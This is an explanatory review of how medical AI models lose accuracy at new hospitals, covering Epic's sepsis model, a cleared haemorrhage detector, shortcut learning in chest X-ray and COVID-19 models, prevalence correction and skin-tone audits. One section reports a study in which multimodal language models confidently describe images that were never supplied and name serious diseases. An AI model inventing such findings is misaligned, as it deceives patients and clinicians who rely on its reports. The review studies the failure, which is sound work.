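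A later period can be a hard test for a model even at the same hospital, because the patients may have changed. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan was using the same sepsis software when COVID-19 patients began to arrive, but paused its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after the first of these patients was admitted, because nurses said there were too many.

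### How large the loss usually is

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, collected 83 papers published between 2015 and April 2021 that reported both internal and external results. Of the 86 algorithms they covered, 70 (81%) did worse on the external data. Performance fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 algorithms (49%), and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%).

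If internal and external scores differed only by luck, about half the algorithms would have scored lower on external data, so 81% scoring lower points to a real and general loss. The size of the loss also matters. A fall in AUC from 0.90 to 0.80 doubles the chance that a random healthy person scores higher than a random sick one, from one in ten to one in five.

More recent reviews also report losses in accuracy. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found a median AUC loss of about 0.03 in CT and MRI studies published since 2022. This is smaller than many of the losses in the earlier review, but it comes from only six studies. The reviewers rejected 211 of the 318 abstracts they found for lack of external validation.

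External validation is still uncommon. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) found it in 18.8% of 213 studies. None of the studies measured how much accuracy dropped with noisier or lower-resolution scans, and the average AUC of the classification studies was 0.96. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) counted validation as external only if it used a different cohort, site or dataset, which excluded held-out development data of any size. Only 20 of 264 studies (7.6%) met this definition, although the median accuracy across the literature was 95.3%. External results were lower than internal results in eight of ten comparisons. The reviewers had sampled the most cited papers on each kind of measurement, so this low rate describes influential work. *Radiology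 artificial intelligence* found external validation in at least 77 of 535 deep learning papers from 2015 to 2019, or 14%.

### Explanations for the cases where accuracy held

*A joint convolutional-recurrent neural network with an attention mechanism* describes a detector of bleeding in the brain, developed with 55,179 head CT scans from five centres. The detector correctly classified 99.4% of the held-out scans. The team then installed it at an independent centre for more than six months, where it correctly classified 96.0% of 452 scans. That is a good result for an unrelated hospital, though the error rate rose from 0.6% to 4%.

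Developers often credit variety in the training data for such results. Suleman and colleagues noticed smaller losses in performance among models trained on data from several centres. The AUC of a commercial program for prostate MRI fell from 0.95 to 0.91, and the accuracy of a classifier for bone metastases fell from 92.3% to 91.1%. But Yu and colleagues found that neither the size of the training set nor the number of contributing institutions had a significant effect. They compared many more algorithms, but these dealt with different diseases, which could easily hide a moderate benefit.

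Studies that train the same kind of model on different data give cleaner evidence. Suleman and colleagues cite one with 610,000 chest X-rays from five institutions, in which models trained on data from all five did better on outside images than models trained at one site. Another trained a network to find multiple sclerosis lesions on brain MRI, with and without extra lesions synthesised by a second network. The external AUC was 0.933 with the synthetic lesions and 0.836 without them. More varied training data therefore probably helps, but training on data from many hospitals does not guarantee accuracy at a new one.

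Some algorithms do well in external tests because the test images are easy. Yu and colleagues, quoted in Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, warn of "misleadingly high" external performance. The largest gain in their review came from a public collection of breast ultrasound images that contained very straightforward examples. Images can also contain clues unrelated to the disease, such as text burned into the picture.

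Small external test sets give imprecise estimates of accuracy. *A transformer-based deep learning algorithm for diagnosing spinal infections* (2026) used an external set of 30 patients. If 15 of 30 patients had a disease and a model found 13 of them, its sensitivity would be 87%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 98%. If the true AUC were 0.90, an estimate from such a set would have a standard error of about 0.06, so chance could produce or hide the loss that Yu and colleagues counted as modest. The spinal study reported its results per CT slice, which increases the number of data points but not the number of patients.

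Publication bias is harder to measure because nobody knows how many failed validations went unpublished. Developers have little reason to report that their model's accuracy fell sharply at a second hospital, so the published losses may understate the true ones. Independent researchers who test a product already on sale have more reason to publish a failure, because it is newsworthy. Their studies are therefore a useful check on developers' figures, though they may be biased toward failures.

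### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known independent test examined Epic Systems' first sepsis model, which used ordinary regression rather than deep learning. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic patient records, built the model from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The software scored each patient every 15 minutes, and a score above the threshold set off an alert. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by 2021, when a University of Michigan team published what it described as the first independent validation.

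The team applied Epic's sepsis prediction model to 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, about 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that at the hospital's threshold, a score of 6, sensitivity was 33%, specificity 83% and positive predictive value 12%. That threshold was within the range Epic suggested.

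The model set off alerts in 18% of all stays, or about 7,000, and 843 of those patients had sepsis. It failed to flag another 1,709 patients with sepsis. Staff had given timely antibiotics to 60% of the patients it failed to flag, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. An alert could have made a difference only for the 183 patients, 7% of those with sepsis, whom the model flagged and who had not received timely antibiotics. If doctors had responded to every score above the threshold, they would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one who developed sepsis in the next four hours.

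Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures arose because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently and counted different scores. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians will recognise, and when. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use and ignored scores that came after treatment had begun. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one.

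In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected to the threshold. The company said that a score of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net", that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one, and that hospitals must tune the model before use. Epic also presented the 183 patients as a success, since staff might otherwise have missed them. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it would also have pushed the sensitivity below 33% and left the AUC unchanged.

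Later tests at other hospitals mostly agreed with the Michigan result. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled 11 results for this first version and found an AUC of 0.65. All 11 fell below Epic's range. Nine came from hospitals in a single network and ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so a test at one hospital would not have reliably predicted performance at the others. Epic's deterioration index, which predicts intensive care transfer or death, performed much closer to Epic's own figure, with a pooled AUC of 0.79 against 0.80, though individual results ranged from 0.63 to 0.85.

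Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the regression with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, and let hospitals adjust the model to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it in live use over 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. The new version was clearly more accurate, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version, which ran silently on the same patients. These figures leave out many of the earliest sepsis cases, 10% to 30% of all cases depending on the site, because the software cannot make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count.

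All four systems had tuned the model on their own records, so this tested it on later patients at the same hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 for the untuned version over 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston, with the scores hidden from staff. Much of the improvement therefore seems not to depend on tuning.

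The same data gave an AUC of 0.62 when the researchers scored each prediction separately, asking whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The usual method uses only each patient's highest score, taken from the eight hours before onset for patients who develop sepsis and from the whole stay for everyone else. It therefore leaves out false alarms earlier in a septic patient's stay, and patients without sepsis, who stayed a median of under five hours, had little time to set off any. Scoring each prediction separately raised the number of false alerts per true alert from six to 24, which is closer to what a nurse on the ward would experience.

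### A cleared detector of brain haemorrhage

Imaging products with regulatory clearance can also fall short of the accuracy figures on which they were cleared. *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues, 2025) examined a year of head CT scans at Emory University in Atlanta that a commercial program had checked for bleeding. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the program on evidence of 93.6% sensitivity and 92.3% specificity. On 48,208 Emory scans, 3,136 of them with a haemorrhage, sensitivity was lower, at 81.5%, and specificity was higher, at 97.4%.

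At those rates the program missed about 580 haemorrhages in a year, compared with about 200 at the sensitivity in the clearance file. It did best on the bleeds that are easiest to see, finding 95.9% of those wider than 10 mm but 75.2% of smaller ones, and 86.8% of fresh bleeds but 66.8% of chronic ones. The full paper, published in December 2025, covered 101,944 scans from 17 hospitals. According to Willemink, in *Real‑world validation still matters for imaging AI*, specificity was 97.6%, but sensitivity among outpatients was only 72.2%. Willemink, who writes for the imaging company Segmed, suspects that the developers trained the program mainly on emergency patients. They have not published details of the training data.

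The reference standard may contain errors because the researchers used an LLM, GPT-4o, to extract the diagnoses from radiologists' written reports, after checking it on 100 reports that doctors had labelled. About 94% of the scans showed no bleeding, so even rare labelling errors could greatly affect the measured sensitivity. If GPT-4o had wrongly found a haemorrhage in just 1% of the negative reports, about 450 of the 3,136 recorded haemorrhages would be false, and the program's sensitivity for the real ones would be about 95%. A check on 100 reports cannot rule out a 1% error rate. Sensitivity differed sharply with the size and age of the bleed, which suggests that many of the misses are real, although a language model is also most likely to misread vague remarks about small or old bleeds.

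### Why a threshold may not transfer

At Emory the program's sensitivity was 12 points lower than in the clearance file, and its specificity was 5 points higher. Slightly lower scores on every scan could explain both changes, because fewer scans with or without the finding would pass the threshold. If the program had only become worse at telling the two groups apart, both figures would usually have fallen.

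A standard approximation gives an idea of how far this goes. Suppose that the scores of people with and without the disease follow two bell curves of equal width. Write z(p) for the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it, and Φ for the reverse operation, which turns a point back into a share. The distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, and the AUC are then

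d = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

The clearance figures give d = 1.52 + 1.43 = 2.95, and the Emory figures give d = 0.90 + 1.94 = 2.84. Both correspond to an AUC of 0.98. If the approximation is roughly right, the program ranked scans almost as well at Emory as in the clearance study but missed nearly three times the share of haemorrhages. Comparing only the AUCs would not have revealed the increase in missed haemorrhages.

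A model can also keep its sensitivity while getting worse at ranking patients. One study in the review by Suleman and colleagues tested a neck fracture detector on older trauma patients. Its sensitivity was almost unchanged, at 86% compared with 85% before, but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. By the same calculation, its AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.87. The reviewers rated the study at high risk of bias because it compared 50 people with fractures to 50 without, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

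At each health system, Wong and colleagues looked for the score at which the second Epic model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

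Michigan and Oregon had similar AUCs, but the required score was 14 at Michigan and 29 at Oregon. With a threshold of 29, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and with a threshold of 14, Oregon would have had many more alerts. In Boston, the score of 25 that Epic recommended for initial evaluation caught 62% of cases, so the suggested threshold happened to work well there.

A hospital can choose its own threshold if it has enough local patients with the disease. Estimating a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points either way takes roughly 140 such patients. If 3.3% of patients develop sepsis, as in the four health systems combined, the hospital would need to follow more than 4,000 stays.

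### Prospective studies in clinics

In 2018 Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published the trial behind the first FDA authorisation of a diagnostic AI system that works without a doctor's interpretation. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care clinics. Clinic staff who were not eye specialists photographed the patients' retinas, and the software classified whether each patient had more than mild diabetic retinopathy. An independent reading centre supplied the reference standard from more detailed images. The system reached 87% sensitivity and 91% specificity, above the minimums of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had set in advance. It could give a result for 96% of participants.

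Prospective studies in general practice have since had mixed results. Jain, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, describe a study at 36 Swedish primary care centres in which a melanoma app had an AUC of 0.960. They rated the study at high risk of bias. The doctors chose which skin lesions to include, and not all lesions had the same confirmatory test. As with the men who had no biopsy in the prostate study, an unconfirmed lesion can be counted as harmless, which may make the app look more accurate than it is.

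Two Australian general practices tested software that looks for glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, in photographs of the retina. The AUC was 0.80, with a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 94.6%, but these figures cover only the 277 of 414 participants whose images the software could analyse. If glaucoma was equally common among the other 137, the software would have identified only about 43% of all participants with the disease, rather than the 65% that a study of stored photographs would have reported after excluding unreadable ones.

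## Why accuracy falls in a new setting

Statisticians describe a set of labelled images by its joint distribution, P(x, y), which gives the frequency of every combination of an image x and a diagnosis y. Under dataset shift, this distribution is different at the new hospital. There are two ways to split it into factors:

P(x, y) = P(y) × P(x | y)

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(y) is how common the diagnosis is, and P(x | y) is the mix of images from patients with that diagnosis. P(x) is the overall mix of images, and P(y | x) is the probability of the diagnosis given the image, which is what a model estimates. The remedy depends on which factor has changed.

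### Kinds of dataset shift

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) classifies shifts by the causal relationship between the image, x, and the label, y. When the label comes from a biopsy, the natural way to split P(x, y) is P(y) × P(x | y), because the tumour determines both the biopsy result and the appearance of the scan. When the label is a radiologist's opinion of the image, P(x) × P(y | x) fits better, because the label depends on the image.

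| Shift | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | How equipment turns the same anatomy into an image | Stronger or weaker MRI magnets, darker or paler tissue stain |
| Prevalence | How common the disease is | A model from a cancer clinic moves to a screening programme |
| Manifestation | How the disease appears in the body | Fresh bleeds in emergency patients, small old ones in outpatients |
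| Annotation | Which label a given image receives | One hospital counts "possible pneumonia" as pneumonia and another does not |
| Population | The mix of ages, sexes and body types | A model developed on younger men meets older ones |

Several of these often happen at once. Castro and colleagues imagine a hospital with older scanners and older patients using a prostate model developed on high-resolution scans of mostly younger men. Cancer risk and image quality both differ between the two groups, so a model trained on data from both could learn that image quality predicts cancer.

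In theory, a population shift does the least harm, because P(y | x) stays the same and a flexible enough model remains valid if its training data included similar patients. An annotation shift is much harder to correct because the same image has different correct answers in different places. For example, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports that 34.2% of chest X-rays at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Many of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to leave the ward, so part of the difference was real. But the labelling program used there also counted pneumonias that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility. The dispute over Epic's model similarly arose from two definitions of sepsis. No formula corrects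 for differing definitions, so someone has to relabel cases under a single rule.

### Correcting for a change in prevalence

If the disease is rarer at the new hospital but looks the same in those who have it, only P(y) has changed. Bayes' rule gives the odds of disease for a patient with image x:

odds of disease = [P(x | ill) / P(x | healthy)] × [P(ill) / P(healthy)]

The first bracket depends only on how images look within each group, so it is the same at both hospitals. Dividing the new hospital's equation by the old one's cancels it, which leaves

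new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

where the prior odds are the share of patients who are ill divided by the share who are healthy.

Suppose a calibrated model from a clinic where 30% of patients are ill gives a patient a 50% risk, or odds of 1. The prior odds at that clinic are 0.30/0.70 = 0.429. At a clinic where 3% of patients are ill, they are 0.03/0.97 = 0.031. Multiplying the patient's odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old, 0.072, gives new odds of 0.072, or a risk of about 7%. *Shift Happens* (2021) sets out the same correction for more than two possible diagnoses, which multiplies each diagnosis's probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one and rescales the results to add up to 1.

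The threshold also has to change. Doctors at the new clinic who want to act on a risk of 10% should set it at 61% on the uncorrected scale. If they left it at 10%, they would flag patients whose true risk was as low as 0.8%.

Like other forms of recalibration, the correction leaves the AUC unchanged. Sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold do not depend on prevalence, so the 12-point fall in the haemorrhage detector's sensitivity at Emory must have another cause, such as different scanners, different kinds of bleed or errors in the labels.

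*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that the formula also leaves any error in the logarithm of the model's odds unchanged. If the model gave a risk of 50% to patients whose true risk was 30%, its odds were 2.3 times too high. After the correction, it would give 6.7% to patients whose true risk was 3.0%, and its odds would still be 2.3 times too high. Classifiers are often overconfident, so *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) advises calibrating them before applying the correction.

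Developers often create this shift themselves by over-representing a rare disease in the training data, as *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) points out. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues ran a competition to measure the consequences, reported in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026). Eleven teams built detectors of early cancerous change in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the lining of the gullet. The organisers resampled the hidden test set to contain 100 normal images for each abnormal one, roughly the ratio in practice. Several detectors were good at ranking abnormal images above normal ones, but at a sensitivity of 90% most had a low positive predictive value, as in the earlier example of breast screening.

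### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

Differences in prevalence also do harm when a model trains on data from several hospitals, because the hospital itself becomes a clue to the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues studied this with 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai and Indiana University. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai films had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out films from the two sites combined, and 0.815 on films from Indiana. But when the held-out films from each training site were tested separately, its AUC was only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

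The combined figure was higher than either hospital's because it includes comparisons between films from different hospitals. If we randomly pick one film with pneumonia and one without from the combined set, about 73% of the time the pneumonia film is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH. A program can rank such a pair correctly just by knowing where each film was taken. Zech and colleagues scored every film by its hospital's pneumonia rate and got an AUC of 0.861 without using the images.

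A network that the team trained to tell the hospitals apart correctly identified 99.95% of NIH films and 99.98% of Mount Sinai films. Metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the film helped, but most regions of the image were enough on their own. Another network separated Mount Sinai's ward patients from its emergency patients without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted, which the researchers noticed only afterwards.

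To test whether the pneumonia models used this clue, the team built five training sets of 20,000 patients. In every set, half the patients came from each hospital and 5% had pneumonia, but the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied from set to set.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, held-out films from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
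| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the link between hospital and diagnosis grew stronger, the network did better on the internal test and worse at Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia films, so its figures are imprecise. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.641 is 0.552 to 0.730. The rise in the internal figures is much more certain.

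### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, many developers took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of everyone else from another, so any consistent difference between the collections also separated the two groups of patients. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this design by combining 408 COVID-19 X-rays, mostly cropped from scientific publications, with 112,120 NIH X-rays from before the pandemic. Its second dataset took both groups from the Valencia region of Spain.

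Networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out films from that dataset and 0.76 on the Spanish films, losing about half of their advantage over guessing. Networks trained on the Spanish data had an AUC of 0.995 on held-out Spanish films and 0.70 on the first dataset, so collecting both groups in one region did not solve the problem. Simpler networks lost as much accuracy. The loss was also as large when the COVID-19 films were limited to those in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so a difference in labelling is unlikely to explain it.

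The researchers then edited a negative film by adding the small text marker that indicates left or right from a COVID-19 film. The network's estimate of the risk of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping randomly chosen patches of the same size changed the estimate much less. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners of the film also raised the estimate, because patients in the COVID-19 collection tended to be positioned that way.

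Some shortcuts worked in both datasets. Networks could identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, with an AUC of at least 0.949 on external X-rays. If COVID-19 was more common in men in both places, a model could use sex to improve its accuracy in an external test too. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that external validation alone may miss a shortcut. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) reported evidence that several hospitals had installed one such detector, COVID-Net, although possibly only for research.

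### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

External validation would not reveal a shortcut that exists in every hospital. Doctors commonly treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a drain into the chest, and the drain is easy to see on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports an AUC of 0.87 for pneumothorax in a network trained on ChestX-ray14, the NIH collection. A radiologist found drains in 80% of the positive test films. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The patients without drains are the ones who need a diagnosis, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

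The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 probably overstates the effect of the drains. *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (Oakden-Rayner, 2019), an earlier audit of the same collection, found that only 60% of the pneumothorax labels on films without a drain were correct. If the other 40% were healthy lungs that the network scored like any other healthy lungs, a network with a true AUC of 0.95 on untreated patients would have a measured AUC of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. But the audit also found that the lungs in films with a drain often no longer looked collapsed, so a network that gave those films high scores had little evidence to use except the drain. The network therefore did use drains as a shortcut, but how much this raised its AUC is uncertain.

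*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a related problem in models that take both images and text. Their average accuracy was good, but it collapsed on particular findings. The researchers repeated their main test on a collection where a radiologist had outlined every pneumothorax, so label errors are a less likely explanation for the results there.

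### Tissue slides that reveal their hospital

*The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) tested for the same effect in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of more than 20,000 slides that many pathology models use for training. Laboratories differ in how they fix, stain and scan tissue. For six types of cancer, a network could identify the hospital that submitted a slide with an average AUC of 0.964 to 0.998. A network that used only the patients' clinical details averaged 0.623, so differences between the patients explain little of the first network's accuracy. *Biased data, biased AI* confirmed the result on 8,579 slides from more than 140 institutions. Even a network trained only on non-medical pictures produced features that identified the institution 70% of the time.

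Howard and colleagues then measured how much this inflates accuracy. They trained networks to predict 58 features, such as mutations, tumour grade and survival. In the usual test, slides from the same hospital could appear in both the training and the test data. In a stricter test, all slides from a hospital went into either the training or the test data. The average AUC was 0.069 lower in the stricter test, and 20 of the 56 features that had seemed predictable no longer were. The AUC for predicting a mutation in the *RHOA* gene in head and neck cancer fell from 0.733 to 0.470, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy fell little for features that pathologists can see, such as tumour grade.

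### Answers without an image

Multimodal LLMs, which accept images as well as text, can answer a question about an image from the question's wording alone. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) gave models 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray showed, but attached no images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions common in benchmark tests, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. The study also asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of missing medical image. The model named diseases far more often than normal results, and common answers included heart attack and melanoma. A failed upload could therefore lead a model to report a serious disease with confidence.

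Across six benchmarks, four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were removed, with medical benchmarks at the upper end. Asadi and colleagues' results for individual models are sometimes lower. On MedXpertQA, a set of specialist-level multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.1 got 65.5% right with the images and 43.9% without them, and Gemini 3 Pro got 77.8% and 37.9%. Random guessing among five options would give 20%. GPT-5.1's score of 65.5% is therefore poor evidence of how well it reads scans, since the images added only about 22 points.

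The team also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model could only have used patterns in the wording and the answer options. Similar patterns may have helped GPT-5 beat the unlicensed doctors on multiple-choice questions.

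Benchmark designers have long checked whether models can answer questions without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse under that instruction than when it received the question without the image and wasn't told it was missing, so the usual check underestimates the problem. Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. Only about a quarter of the questions in three benchmarks remained, and GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

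That last figure exaggerates the problem, because it is below the 20% that random guessing would give. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions by luck, and the procedure deletes those questions too. The remaining questions are disproportionately ones whose wording points to a wrong answer. The researchers say the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models involved.

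Models do use images when the questions require them. *MedRealMM* (2026) took its questions from online consultations in China where the patient's photograph mattered to the doctor's reply. Adding the photographs raised the leading models' scores by 14 to 20 points and in some cases nearly doubled them.

### What the remedies recover

Recalibration works well when only prevalence has changed. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, trained networks on 30 medical image tasks and resampled the test images to make some classes up to ten times as common as others. Temperature scaling, a popular method that divides all of a network's raw scores by one number, was not enough. Adding a correction for the estimated local prevalence kept the calibration error close to zero and reduced wrong decisions by 25% on average. The method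 needs no labelled local images. However, the test images came from the same sources as the training images, so these results are a best case. Of 53 papers that used the same data, only one mentioned recalibration.

Setting a new threshold locally can help when a model's scores have shifted but still rank cases well. Godau and colleagues found that thresholds tuned on development data did not carry over when prevalence changed. At Emory, the bell-curve approximation used earlier suggests that a lower threshold could have restored the haemorrhage detector's sensitivity to 93.6%, with a specificity of about 91%. The detector would then have found about 380 more haemorrhages in the year and raised about 3,000 more false alarms.

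Neither method helps much when a model relies on a shortcut, because both leave the ranking of patients unchanged. By the same approximation, a COVID-19 detector with an AUC of 0.992 can catch 90% of cases while correctly ruling out the disease in 98% of people without it. At the external AUC of 0.76, a threshold that catches 90% of cases correctly rules out the disease in only 39% of people without it.

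Fine-tuning on local cases can improve the ranking because it changes the features that the network uses. Zech and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the possible gain, although they trained on each hospital's films in full instead of fine-tuning on a few. At Mount Sinai, the network trained on the hospital's own films had an AUC of 0.802, against 0.695 for the one trained on NIH films. At the NIH, the local network's lead was smaller, 0.750 against 0.717. But local data also contain shortcuts. Pneumonia was more common in Mount Sinai's ward patients than in its emergency patients (41.1% against 32.8%), and the two groups' films were easy to tell apart, so a model trained there could learn to use the department as a clue.

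Training on data from more than one hospital gave mixed results. At Indiana, the network trained on both other hospitals had an AUC of 0.815, against 0.725 and 0.756 for the networks trained on one, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the difference could be due to chance. How the cases are distributed between hospitals seems to matter as much as the number of hospitals. When both training hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the AUC at Indiana was 0.732, compared with 0.641 when their rates differed most. Balancing the rates is possible only if each hospital supplies images of both sick and healthy patients, which was not the case in the COVID-19 collections.

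Image harmonisation adjusts images from different places to look more alike. Howard and colleagues tried several ways of standardising the colours of their slides, but networks could still identify the hospital with an average AUC above 0.85. The best method roughly halved the share of features that became undetectable in the stricter test, from 35.7% to 17.5%. Domain adaptation goes further and can train a network to produce features that do not reveal the source of the image. DeGrave and colleagues point out that this cannot work when source and diagnosis coincide, since removing one removes the other. Castro and colleagues warn that it can do harm when prevalence differs between the sources.

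Software can also try to detect unfamiliar inputs and withhold a score for them. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) reports that existing methods catch stark outliers but have difficulty detecting subtle changes in image acquisition that still reduce accuracy. They are also poorly suited to detecting shortcuts, because an X-ray with a familiar marker in the usual corner looks ordinary. A more direct check for answers that don't depend on the image is to compare the model's answers with and without it. In a companion study of heart images, Asadi and colleagues report that a system built on this comparison eliminated invented findings without losing diagnostic accuracy.

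## Differences in accuracy between groups of patients

Accuracy can also differ between patients at the same hospital. A subgroup audit checks for this by scoring one model, usually at one threshold, separately for each sex, age band, ethnic group, skin tone or type of insurance. A model can perform very badly in a small group with little effect on its overall accuracy. In one audit, a skin cancer model had a sensitivity of 69% on light skin and 23% on dark skin. If 5% of the cancers in a test set were on dark skin, that model's overall sensitivity would be 67%, only two percentage points lower than on light skin.

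### Skin cancer on light and dark skin

Those two sensitivities come from *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022). The team collected 656 photographs of lesions that Stanford's clinics had biopsied and graded each patient's skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, from type I (always burns in the sun) to type VI (never burns). They matched patients with dark skin (V–VI) to patients with light skin (I–II) by diagnosis, age, sex and date. They then ran three existing models on the photographs, using the thresholds chosen on the models' original data.

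| | ModelDerm | DeepDerm | HAM 10000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC reported earlier | 0.93–0.94 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| AUC, all 656 photographs | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| AUC, light skin | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| AUC, dark skin | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Sensitivity, light skin | 41% | 69% | poor |
| Sensitivity, dark skin | 12% | 23% | poor |

DeepDerm found about 34 of 49 cancers on light skin and 11 of 48 on dark skin. The samples are small, but the 95% confidence intervals, roughly 55% to 80% and 13% to 37%, do not overlap. Each model's AUC fell by at least 0.25 overall on the new photographs, which is more than the gap of 0.09 to 0.15 between light and dark skin. Part of the drop must come from the choice of lesions, since a doctor had found every one of them suspicious enough to biopsy.

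The average gap across the literature is smaller. The December 2025 meta-analysis *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* found that AUC was 0.07 lower on darker skin. How researchers define the groups can reverse the result. In *Use of convolutional neural networks in skin lesion analysis*, a model had an AUC of 0.80 on light skin and 0.76 on medium and dark skin, but 0.78 for patients who identified as white and 0.90 for those who did not. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* adds that the Fitzpatrick scale was never meant as a general measure of skin tone, and that comparative studies have questioned its repeatability.

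Some systems outline a lesion before they classify it, so a bad outline can spoil the diagnosis. Bencevic, Habijan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding skin color bias in deep learning-based skin lesion segmentation*, tested standard outlining networks on 1,758 images. They compared each network's outline with the reference one using the Dice score, where 1 is perfect agreement:

Dice = 2 × area inside both outlines / (area inside the first + area inside the second)

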